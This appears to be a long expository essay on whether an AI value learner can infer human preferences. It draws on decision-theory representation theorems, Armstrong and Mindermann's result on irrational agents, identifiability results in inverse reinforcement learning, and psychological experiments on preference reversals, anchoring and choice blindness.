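Schroeder's own answer is reward, a term he takes from theories of learning. A reward in this sense is whatever tends to produce a signal that strengthens the mental habits leading up to it. To want your team to win is for your brain to treat the thought or sight of its winning as a reward. Schroeder draws on neuroscience to argue that the same system influences both movement and pleasure, which would explain why reward, movement and pleasure so often go together. An obvious objection is that we can imagine a creature that seeks things out and enjoys getting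 them but never learns in this way, and it would be strange to say that it wants nothing.

An AI with a brain readout would first have to choose among these accounts. It could look for whatever drives Fred's movements, whatever gives him pleasure, or whatever trains his habits. All three might give the same answer for the diamond, but different answers for a smoker who reaches for cigarettes he no longer enjoys.

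Other philosophers think that to desire something is to judge it good, or for it to seem good. This would cause trouble for the procedure that worked in the example of the two boxes, where the AI corrected Fred's beliefs and preserved his desires. If a desire is a kind of belief about what is good, the AI has to decide whether to correct it or preserve it.

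## Mathematical limits on inferring preferences from choices

A value learner that could not find desires in a brain might still work them out from choices. Economists have inferred preferences this way since the 1940s, and two theorems seem to show that it can work.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a representation theorem for lotteries with known probabilities. Their axioms require that a person can compare any two lotteries and never ranks lotteries in a circle. If the person ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good to them as B. If they prefer A to B, adding the same chance of some third prize to both must not reverse the preference. Anyone who obeys these axioms chooses as if they had a utility function and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility.

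The proof also shows how to find the utilities. Suppose Fred, the man with the two boxes, would rather have a diamond than a ruby, and a ruby than nothing. We give the diamond a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0, then ask him for the lowest chance of winning the diamond he would accept in exchange for a guaranteed ruby. If he says 60%, the ruby has a utility of 0.6, and he will take it over a coin toss for the diamond. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but his choices determine everything else.

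We usually have to choose without being told the probabilities, so in 1954 Leonard Savage started from choices between acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. To measure Fred's confidence that the diamond is in box A, we can offer him a choice between a prize if it is there and the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If he is indifferent when 80 of the balls are red, his probability for box A is 0.8. Savage proved that if a person's choices obey his axioms, we can describe them with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit.

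This looks like what CEV requires. The AI would watch Fred choose, calculate *p* and *u*, replace *p* with the truth and keep *u*. Choice experiments show that real people often break the axioms, but the procedure has problems even for someone who never does.

### Describing someone as a maximiser

Savage proved that Fred chooses as if he had the probabilities *p* and the utilities *u* and maximised expected utility, but not that Fred actually has them or maximises anything. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we could also represent a bank machine as a very hard-working human clerk.

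An example about Sherlock Holmes illustrates the gap between a person's actual beliefs and desires and those that a representation theorem infers from his choices. Suppose Holmes maximises expected utility and wants to keep Irene Adler safe. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to choose unchanged. He now wants to put Adler in danger and is confident that he knows how, but he goes on protecting her. The theorem assigns him the same probability function *p* and utility function *u* as before, because it uses only his choices.

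Meacham and Weisberg argue that ruling out such a mind would require an extra psychological assumption, which the theorem does not supply, about how closely beliefs and desires are tied to choices. They also doubt that the tie is very close. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also notes that the probabilities constructed from someone's preferences need not match their degrees of belief.

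In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda argued that even the rule of maximising expected utility is only one way to describe a person who obeys the axioms. Fred's confidence, for example, can be scored from 1 to 10 by multiplying his probability by 9 and adding 1. Box A then scores 8.2 and box B scores 2.8. These scores are not probabilities on any scale, because they add up to 11 when certainty is only 10. But if Fred subtracts 1 from each score before multiplying it by the utility of the diamond, box A comes out at 7.2 and box B at 1.8. These are nine times their expected utilities, so he still asks for box A. In every choice he could face, this rule picks the same option as maximising expected utility.

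These two descriptions may express the same belief in different units, or they may be different theories of the person's psychology. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper that builds on Zynda's example, examines when such descriptions differ in substance and when they differ only in notation. It argues that until we can answer that, it is unclear what it means to describe someone's confidence as a probability at all.

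We could avoid the problem by defining a person's utilities as the numbers the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, a preprint of the same paper, illustrate the drawback with a dieter who gives in to temptation. If his choices define his utilities, he must have valued the treat more, all things considered. Utility is then only what remains of preference after we factor out belief, and it includes every impulse strong enough to move him, so an AI that served this utility function would keep bringing him treats.

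The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested that a person like this prefers to have the treat but would prefer not to have that preference. Fred was in the same position when he wanted a diamond from a war zone and wished he didn't. Meacham and Weisberg object that on Jeffrey's account the dieter makes no mistake, since he acts on the preferences he has and cannot change them at will, but most dieters would say they do make a mistake.

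### One set of bets, two sets of beliefs

Even if we know that someone maximises expected utility, we may not be able to infer their beliefs from their choices. The urn question measured Fred's confidence only if he would value the prize equally wherever the diamond turned out to be, and people often care more about a prize in some circumstances than in others.

A woman might be indifferent between a ticket that pays £100 if her football team wins tonight and one that pays £100 if it loses. She may think a win and a loss are equally likely, and value the money equally either way. If the £100 has a utility of 10, each ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Or she may be 80% sure her team will win, but value the money four times as much if it loses, because it would console her. If the £100 has a utility of 6.25 after a win and 25 after a loss, the tickets have expected utilities of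 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 and 0.2 × 25 = 5.

Offering her more bets on the match won't help. To get from the toss-up account to the consolation account, we multiplied the probability of a win by 1.6 and divided the utility of anything she might receive after a win by 1.6. For a loss, we multiplied the probability by 0.4 and divided the utilities by 0.4. Every bet therefore has the same value on both accounts. We can do this with any other probability function *q*, as long as *p* and *q* are both above zero in every state:

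*p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) = *q*(*s*) × [*u*(*a*, *s*) × *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]

Savage gets a unique probability function because he considers only utilities that do not depend on the state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane analysed this restriction in 1990. Meacham and Weisberg cite their work in noting that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent people whose utilities vary with the state, as ours arguably do.

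The two accounts of the football fan predict all the same bets but imply different volitions. Suppose the true chance of a win is 70%, and an AI corrects her belief while preserving her desires. On the toss-up account, the ticket for a win is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the ticket for a loss is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the AI should get her the ticket for a win. On the consolation account, they are worth 0.7 × 6.25 = 4.375 and 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, so it should get her the ticket for a loss. The AI's choice of ticket depends on the account in this way whenever the true chance of a win is between 50% and 80%.

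In practice we would ask her how likely she thinks a win is, or notice whether a defeat surprises her. These are good ways to find out, but they use evidence other than her choices between bets.

### Cake or salad

Unlike the football fan, some people make mistakes in pursuing what they want, and a value learner has to allow for this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if we assume nothing about the kind of mistakes a person makes, we can't use their behaviour to rule out any preference.

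Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p* (here no longer a probability). The planner turns the rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The behaviour is a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the AI already knows the whole policy, so it can predict the person perfectly and has nothing more to learn by watching, like Dennett's Martians, who could predict every movement of a stockbroker.

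Suppose Anna always chooses cake over salad. Armstrong and Mindermann's method produces three accounts of her, labelled rational, anti-rational and indifferent in the table. If she were on a diet, her friends might give a fourth account, that she is weak-willed.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What Anna is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | She wants cake and takes it |
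| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | She dislikes cake and always acts against her own wishes |
| Indifferent: picks cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing and takes cake by reflex |
| Weak-willed: adds 0.5 to cake because it is tempting, then picks the higher total | 0.4 | 0.6 | She would rather have salad but gives in |

An AI that accepted the rational account would bring her cake. If it accepted the anti-rational or weak-willed account, it would bring her salad, and if it accepted the indifferent account, it could bring either.

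Watching Anna for longer would not rule out either account. Suppose she takes a longer way home that doesn't pass the bakery. Most people would infer that she is guarding against temptation, but we can fit the rational account to this behaviour by adding a reward for the long walk, and the anti-rational account by adding a penalty for it that she perversely seeks out. If she says "I wish I hadn't eaten that", her statement is also behaviour, and we can adjust both accounts to fit it in the same way.

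Anyone's behaviour can be described as rational, anti-rational or indifferent to reward. If whatever the person does in each situation gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, a planner that picks the highest reward will reproduce their behaviour exactly. The anti-rational account reverses the signs of both the rewards and the planner, so that the planner picks the lowest reward. The indifferent account writes the behaviour into the planner and sets all the rewards to zero. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove more generally that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

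Hedging does not help the AI much either. Regret measures how much worse someone does, by their own reward function, than they could have done. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and cake is worth −1 to Anna and salad 1. If the AI brings her cake, her regret is 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin to choose, she gets 0 on average instead of 1, so her regret is 1, half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that every strategy has a regret of at least half the maximum on some reward function.

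The natural reply is that the anti-rational Anna is a silly hypothesis. Any set of data fits endlessly many hypotheses, and scientists cope with this partly by favouring simple ones, a policy known as Occam's razor. Perhaps the AI should do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument that this does not exclude the strange accounts has three steps:

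1. Applying Anna's planner to her reward function produces her behaviour. A program that describes both is therefore almost a program for her behaviour already, and cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour.
2. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts consist of her behaviour and a few extra instructions. "Assign 1 to whatever she does" is a short instruction, and so is "pick the highest".
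3. These accounts are therefore about as simple as any account that fits her can be.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for everything Anna would ever do is a million bits long. No account that fits her behaviour could be much shorter than that, and the three strange accounts might be a few hundred bits longer.

The argument about minus signs is simpler still, and I think more damaging to Occam's razor.

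Reversing the sign of every reward in the true account of Anna, and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, produces a false account that predicts the same behaviour. The two reversals cancel, and they make the account only two minus signs longer. Even if the true account were the simplest of all, the reversed one would be almost as simple. An AI that believed the reversed account would work against everything Anna wants.

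Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true account is probably much more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify how strong each of Anna's biases is and when it operates. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that behaviour alone does not settle these details, because people's judgements of rationality vary. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same actions differently, and in another, people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An account of Anna's biases would therefore contain information about both Anna and whoever is judging her.

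This part of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, since defining a reasonable account exactly would solve most of the problem. Their proofs also depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the code for the true account is "0". They exclude such languages by requiring that operations like reversing a sign take only a short program, which seems fair.

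### What remains unknown about a rational person

Most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning avoid Anna's problem by assuming a planner, usually a rational or nearly rational one. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the field's central problem in 2000, they acknowledged that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every option is then equally good.

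A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often but not always. If cake has value *v*(cake) to Anna and salad has value *v*(salad), the probability that she takes cake is

*e*^*v*(cake) / (*e*^*v*(cake) + *e*^*v*(salad))

If she takes cake 73% of the time, cake's value must be 1 higher than salad's. Cake and salad could have values of 1 and 0, or 101 and 100, since only the difference affects her choices.

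Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguish ambiguity like this, which they call representational, from experimental ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is unavoidable but superficial, because adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change how a rational person ranks the options. Experimental ambiguity arises because the AI has seen the person in too few environments.

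An example of the experimental kind concerns when a reward arrives. Suppose Anna gets 2 points from the taste of cake, and a reward one day away counts for 0.8 of its full value to her. If she instead got nothing from the taste but 2.5 points the next day from the memory of eating it, the cake would be worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points when she chooses, so she would be just as keen on it. She gets the memory whatever she does the next day, so it doesn't affect her choices then either.

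Mathematicians call this potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(*s*) to each state *s*, and define a new reward function

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*)

where β is the discount (0.8 for Anna), *s*′ is the next state and E is an average over the states that might come next. In her case, Φ is −2.5 for the day after eating cake and 0 everywhere else. The formula then removes 2 points from the taste and adds 2.5 to the day after.

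Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch studied this ambiguity for noisily rational agents in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits them and two economists, Magnac and Thesmar, with the central theorem, which says that behaviour in one environment determines the reward function only up to this kind of shift, however much data we have. The theorem assumes that we know the discount and how actions lead to outcomes. If Anna has false beliefs about what will happen, the AI must learn those too, so it faces the football fan's problem again.

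Recent work has mostly extended this result or proposed ways to choose a reward function despite it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it for much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that the rewards for things a person never does are also undetermined. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for any values we assign to a person's future states, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the behaviour. The paper chooses among these functions by favouring those with a simple structure, such as those that are mostly zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) instead adopts a normalisation, a rule that selects one reward function from each set of functions that fit equally well. These rules give a unique answer, but they are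 no evidence that the person has that reward function.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for rewards that lead to approximately the same strategic behaviour as a player's exact rewards, without trying to recover the exact ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. This improved route quality by 16–24% on Google's measure. A navigation app can suggest better routes without knowing whether a driver enjoys the scenery at the time or in retrospect.

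*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar distinction. Inferred rewards need not match a person's real intentions if the aim is to imitate that person, but the match is crucial if the aim is to understand what the person wants. CEV has the second, more demanding aim, because it depends on what people would want in circumstances very unlike any in which they have been observed.

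### More environments and better models of error

Observing a rational person's choices in more environments is a good way to reduce ambiguity about their preferences. For example, we could offer Anna a cake that she knows she will have forgotten by morning. She will still want it if she enjoys the taste, but not if she enjoys only the memory. Skalse and Abate report that Cao and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by combining environments in this way, and Amin and Singh proved that a well-chosen set can eliminate the experimental kind of ambiguity. In one of the settings they study, a small number of environments is enough.

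This experiment does not help if the person is irrational. The anti-rational Anna would refuse the forgettable cake if she secretly enjoyed the taste and accept it if she didn't, so the AI would draw the wrong conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing someone in more environments cannot remove the ambiguity they describe.

Another approach is to build known human errors into the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient for immediate rewards. Suppose cake gives Anna 6 points when she eats it, salad gives her 10 points of better health a day later, and she divides each reward by one plus the number of days she must wait. If she chooses at lunchtime, cake is worth 6 and salad 10/2 = 5, so she takes cake. If she orders a week ahead, cake is worth 6/8 = 0.75 and salad 10/9 ≈ 1.11, so she orders salad. The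 same rewards explain both choices, whereas an AI that assumed a steady discount would have to treat one of them as noise.

The AI might conclude that Anna really prefers salad and that choosing cake today is a mistake. But she might say that immediate pleasure is part of what she wants, and that ordering salad last week was the mistake. The calculation fits her behaviour equally well either way. To classify her impatience as a bias, the AI needs an assumption about which of her choices to trust.

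Any such model will also be wrong in some respects, which researchers call misspecification. Skalse and Abate think eliminating it will never be realistic, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. They therefore derive exact conditions under which a wrong model still leads to sound conclusions. They also review earlier evidence. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, though the errors shrink as the models improve. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that a mistake about which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic. If the salad had sold out before Anna reached the counter, for example, we can't infer from her choice of cake which she prefers.

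Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), contrasts models that researchers improve by hand with models that an AI learns from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried the learning approach in 2019. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss an early version of the work, it relied on one of two assumptions. The first was that people are close to noisily rational, so the AI could start from that model and adjust it to fit their systematic errors. The second was that the AI already knew the rewards in some examples and could learn the planner from them. For example, it might watch Anna play a game for money, learn what mistakes she makes, and assume she makes similar mistakes about food.

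Both assumptions are plausible, and either would exclude the anti-rational Anna. But the AI can't learn either from her behaviour. It has to assume that she wanted the money in the game, and that a person who plays carelessly will eat carelessly too. Skalse and Abate say that Shah and colleagues found significant practical challenges with this approach. Armstrong and Mindermann still call the approach a promising first try.

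Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which rewards a person is likely to have. One example is Dennett's rule of attributing to a creature the desires it ought to have. Another might be that people who calmly and repeatedly regret a choice are usually right to regret it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. They hope that a few normative assumptions, combined with enough data, would allow an AI to infer the rest. Armstrong later tried to develop a full method for doing this.

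### Whether there is anything to find

None of these results proves that Anna has no definite preferences. If several accounts fit her behaviour, she may have definite preferences that it doesn't reveal, or she may not have definite preferences.

A rectangle with an area of 12 could have sides of 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, and you could find out which by measuring them. But no measurement could show how much of the area is due to the width and how much to the height, because that question has no answer.

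The football fan's bets reveal only the products of her probabilities and utilities. If she has a definite degree of confidence in her team, other evidence could reveal it, such as a forecast in her diary. But perhaps her hope and confidence are so entangled that she expects a win when cheering and a defeat when deciding whether to bet. Asking how much of her attitude to the ticket is belief and how much is desire may then be like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width and how much from its height.

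Meacham and Weisberg's example of Holmes assumes that there is more to belief and desire than choice. Someone who thinks a preference is only a pattern of choice, and desires are whatever best explains that pattern, would have to say the injured Holmes still wants to protect Irene Adler. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat degrees of belief and utilities as theoretical notions for psychologists to investigate, and accept that these may turn out not to be viable. Their argument shows that the theorems cannot settle in advance whether the notions are viable.

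Armstrong and Mindermann's result is also compatible with either view. They write as though Anna has a true reward function, but they call an account reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. Because people often agree about who is being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions we did not learn from observation. People who share these assumptions would agree whether or not the assumptions correspond to something in Anna. If they do, an AI that adopted them could discover what she wants. If they are instead a convention for judging one another, the AI would be applying that convention to her.

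A brain readout might help, because it records how Anna comes to take the cake as well as the fact that she does. Her brain may have a part that stores goals and a part that searches for ways to achieve them, like Wei Dai's planning robot. That would be a reason to reject the indifferent account, on which she has no goals.

Looking inside an agent would not automatically rule out the opposite interpretation of its preferences. Imagine a robot that stores a number for each option and always picks the option with the lowest number. We would call the numbers costs and say that the robot is sensibly avoiding them. Someone could insist that the numbers are rewards and that the robot is perverse, and the robot's memory would look exactly the same.

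## Choice experiments: how stable human preferences are

We found the utility of a ruby by asking Fred for the lowest chance of winning a diamond that he would accept instead. We assumed that his answer would match if we asked another way, for instance by having him name a price for each stone. Psychologists and economists have tested that assumption on real people since the 1960s, mostly with small gambles, because they can state a gamble exactly and work out what a consistent person would do.

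### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

A safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. A long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted that many people would choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Their earlier work suggested that people focus most on the probabilities when they choose between bets, and on the amounts of money when they price them.

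In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in six such pairs, picking the safe bet about half the time. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Indifference does not explain this. The students had rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 to 4. When they chose the safe bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later contradicted themselves and 3.06 if they didn't.

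The second experiment asked students for the most they would pay to play each bet, which produced lower prices and fewer reversals. The third used only 14 students, but each made every choice and named every price three times, heard his earlier answers before giving the final one, and played the bets for money.

The pricing procedure in the third experiment rewarded honest pricing. After the student named his price, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to produce an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the offer, and otherwise he played it. His price determined whether he sold but not how much he received for the sale, so he did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to him.

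| Experiment | Students | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| 2: buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| 3: selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

The percentages in the third column are out of the occasions when students chose the safe bet, and those in the last column are out of the occasions when they chose the long shot.

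People make mistakes, so some inconsistency is to be expected. To see whether mistakes could explain all of it, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that each student has one true preference and sometimes reports the opposite. Let *p* be the probability that he truly prefers the safe bet, *r* his error rate in choosing and *s* his error rate in pricing. The chance that he chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher is

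*p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*)

and the chance of the opposite reversal is

*pr*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*s*

In the first experiment these two patterns made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses. The model fits those figures only if *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.295, but *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25. The other two experiments required 0.315 and 0.270, which are also impossible. The model assumes that a student is equally likely to make a mistake whichever bet he prefers, so a more elaborate theory of error might fit better.

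Across the 49 pairs in the second experiment, the size of the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of students who priced the long shot higher, but almost no correlation (−0.03) with the number who chose the safe bet. Differences in the possible losses affected choices but not prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly.

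One student chose the safe bet all three times he was offered a pair like the one above, but he always asked a higher price for the long shot. According to a transcript of his interview with Lichtenstein and Slovic, his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. If he would also buy at those prices, a trader could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, which he says he would rather play, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and own neither bet, and the trader could repeat the cycle.

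Economists call this a money pump. The experimenters tried to talk 11 of the 14 students out of their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump, but two insisted that their original answers expressed their true feelings.

Many economists suspected that the result was an artefact. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible explanations for the result, including confusion, weak incentives and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, who had a reputation for deceiving people.

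In their main comparison, 44 students received a flat payment and 46 played for real stakes. Students who chose the safe bet reversed their preference 56% of the time with the flat payment and 70% of the time with real stakes. Reversals in the other direction remained rare. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lose money on average.

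A value learner would infer that these people prefer the safe bet if it used their choices as data, but the opposite if it used the prices they named. It could average the two results, but it would still have no way to determine which to trust.

### Preferences formed by asking

Many psychologists, including Slovic, concluded that people often have no ranking of their options until someone asks for one. They may know that they like money and dislike risk, but not how much money they would give up to avoid a given risk. When asked, they work out an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call a preference formed this way a constructed preference.

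It can be hard to distinguish construction from noise, since both make answers vary. If people had a definite ranking and reported it with random errors, their answers would scatter around it, and averaging enough of them would reveal it. If they construct the ranking, the wording or format of the question should push their answers in a predictable direction, and averaging more answers in the same format would only measure that format's effect more precisely. The lopsided reversals fit the prediction for construction.

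If people construct their preferences when asked, one answer could also influence the next. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested this with arbitrary numbers. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of chocolates. For each product, students wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. A random device determined which answer would count, and some students did buy something.

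The digits are effectively random, but the fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, compared with $16.09 from the fifth with the lowest. For an ordinary bottle of Côtes du Rhône, the averages were $27.91 and $8.64. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* concludes that the same person could value the same item at $10 or $30, depending on historical accidents like this.

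Yet more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the highly rated wine than for the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary prices and consistent rankings coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that someone might begin with only a vague range for each wine, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary one and $10 to $50 for the highly rated one. If an anchor of $25 leads her to say that she would buy the ordinary wine at that price, she will say that the highly rated one is worth more than $25. Her answers will be consistent from then on, and an observer who saw only those answers would think she had known all along what the wines were worth to her.

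This would be a problem for the representation theorems. A person who remembers her earlier answers and tries to be consistent with them could satisfy the axioms. An AI could then calculate her utility function, but that function would depend partly on her social security number.

The students may have been unsure what the products cost in shops, so Ariely and colleagues next used something with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people at MIT, mostly students, and asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. A third group heard no price. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for listening to 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise. They did this nine times, under a procedure that rewarded honest answers.

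People who had heard "50 cents" asked for 59.6 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents for those who had heard "10 cents". They had all heard the noise before naming a price, so they knew what it was like. In another experiment, anchors also affected how people traded one unpleasant experience for another, so the effect isn't limited to money.

### How strong the anchors are

The anchoring results had a large influence on economics, but they are less secure than the preference reversals. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment as closely as they could with 116 students in Bologna. The students who heard the high anchor asked for 25.2 cents on average, about 29% more than the 19.6 cents asked by those who heard the low one. In the original experiment, the difference was 50%.

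With so few students, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if anchors had no effect (*p* = 0.253). Maniadis and colleagues also followed the original method of counting any answer above 100 cents as 101, and without that adjustment the two averages were practically identical.

Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, objected to treating this as a failed replication. Nearly half the Bologna students' prices were 10 cents or less. People tend to round small amounts, and a price near zero has little room to fall, so even a strong anchor might have had little visible effect. The results were compatible with both no effect and quite a large one. They also pointed out that the original paper had found the effect in five studies, and that selective reporting was unlikely to explain the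 pattern of results.

Maniadis and colleagues also cautioned that their experiment was small and that its range of plausible effects probably overlapped with the original's. A precise comparison is impossible because the original data from the noise experiment are lost.

Later evidence is mixed. The Data Colada post reports two successful repetitions of the social security experiment, one with real purchases. However, in a large test with bottles of wine, a transparently random price had no effect on what people asked for. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes earlier findings on anchors and preferences as inconsistent, whereas anchors reliably affect guesses about facts. Anchors can probably change people's valuations, but the threefold differences in the keyboard experiment are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

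### Defending a choice you did not make

An AI might try to resolve such inconsistencies by asking people for their reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested how much people know about their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

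The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. Even when people who said afterwards that they had suspected something were included, the total was no more than 26%. They were no better at noticing swaps between faces that looked very different.

Most of them then explained why they had chosen the face in their hand. Some mentioned features that only this face had, which could not have been the reason for their original choice. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. A few people gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as her smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

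People can also fail to notice changes to their answers on more serious matters than faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a survey of moral principles and current political controversies. A hidden mechanism in the paper form reversed the meaning of two statements after people had answered, so that someone who had opposed a policy now appeared to support it. When the experimenters asked people to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

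The trick can also change later preferences. Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014) that people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again. Strandberg and colleagues found in 2018 that a similar trick changed people's political attitudes, and that the change was still detectable a week later. These results support the idea that people partly infer what they like from what they believe they chose.

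But choice blindness is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it first appears. A person who did prefer one face may still miss the swap because he has a poor memory for faces. In the original experiment, the overall pattern of choices was the same whether people had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked, which suggests that the participants as a group were responding to something fairly definite. The experiment shows more clearly that people can be wrong about why they chose. Yudkowsky's second Fred, who hates Steve but has convinced himself that he has a nobler motive, is making an ordinary mistake of this kind.

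### Preferences that people discover

Although Plott had failed to make the reversals disappear, he proposed in 1996 that people have consistent underlying preferences but need practice to find out what they are. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. In an unfamiliar situation, people act impulsively or misunderstand the task. With repetition, feedback and a reason to care, they learn to choose what they actually want. On this view, most of the experiments above tested people before they had learned to do this.

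Unlike the construction thesis, this predicts that the inconsistencies should fade as people gain experience. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested this with auctions in which people do best by bidding honestly, because the price depends on somebody else's bid. They saw the usual reversals in the first round. After five rounds, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and reversals towards the long shot were no more common than reversals towards the safe bet.

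Something about the market, beyond practice alone, seems to have mattered. When people priced the bets on their own instead of in an auction, the results were similar to the auction's in the first round but differed by the fifth.

John List, who co-wrote the Bologna replication, found a comparable effect outside the laboratory. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), he studied the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value something more once they own it. At a sports card show, he gave each participant one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia at random and offered to swap it for the other. About half the participants would be given the piece they liked less, so about half should swap if owning an item makes no difference to how much people like it. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors swapped, compared with nearly half of professional dealers. Ordinary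 visitors who were frequent traders behaved much like dealers.

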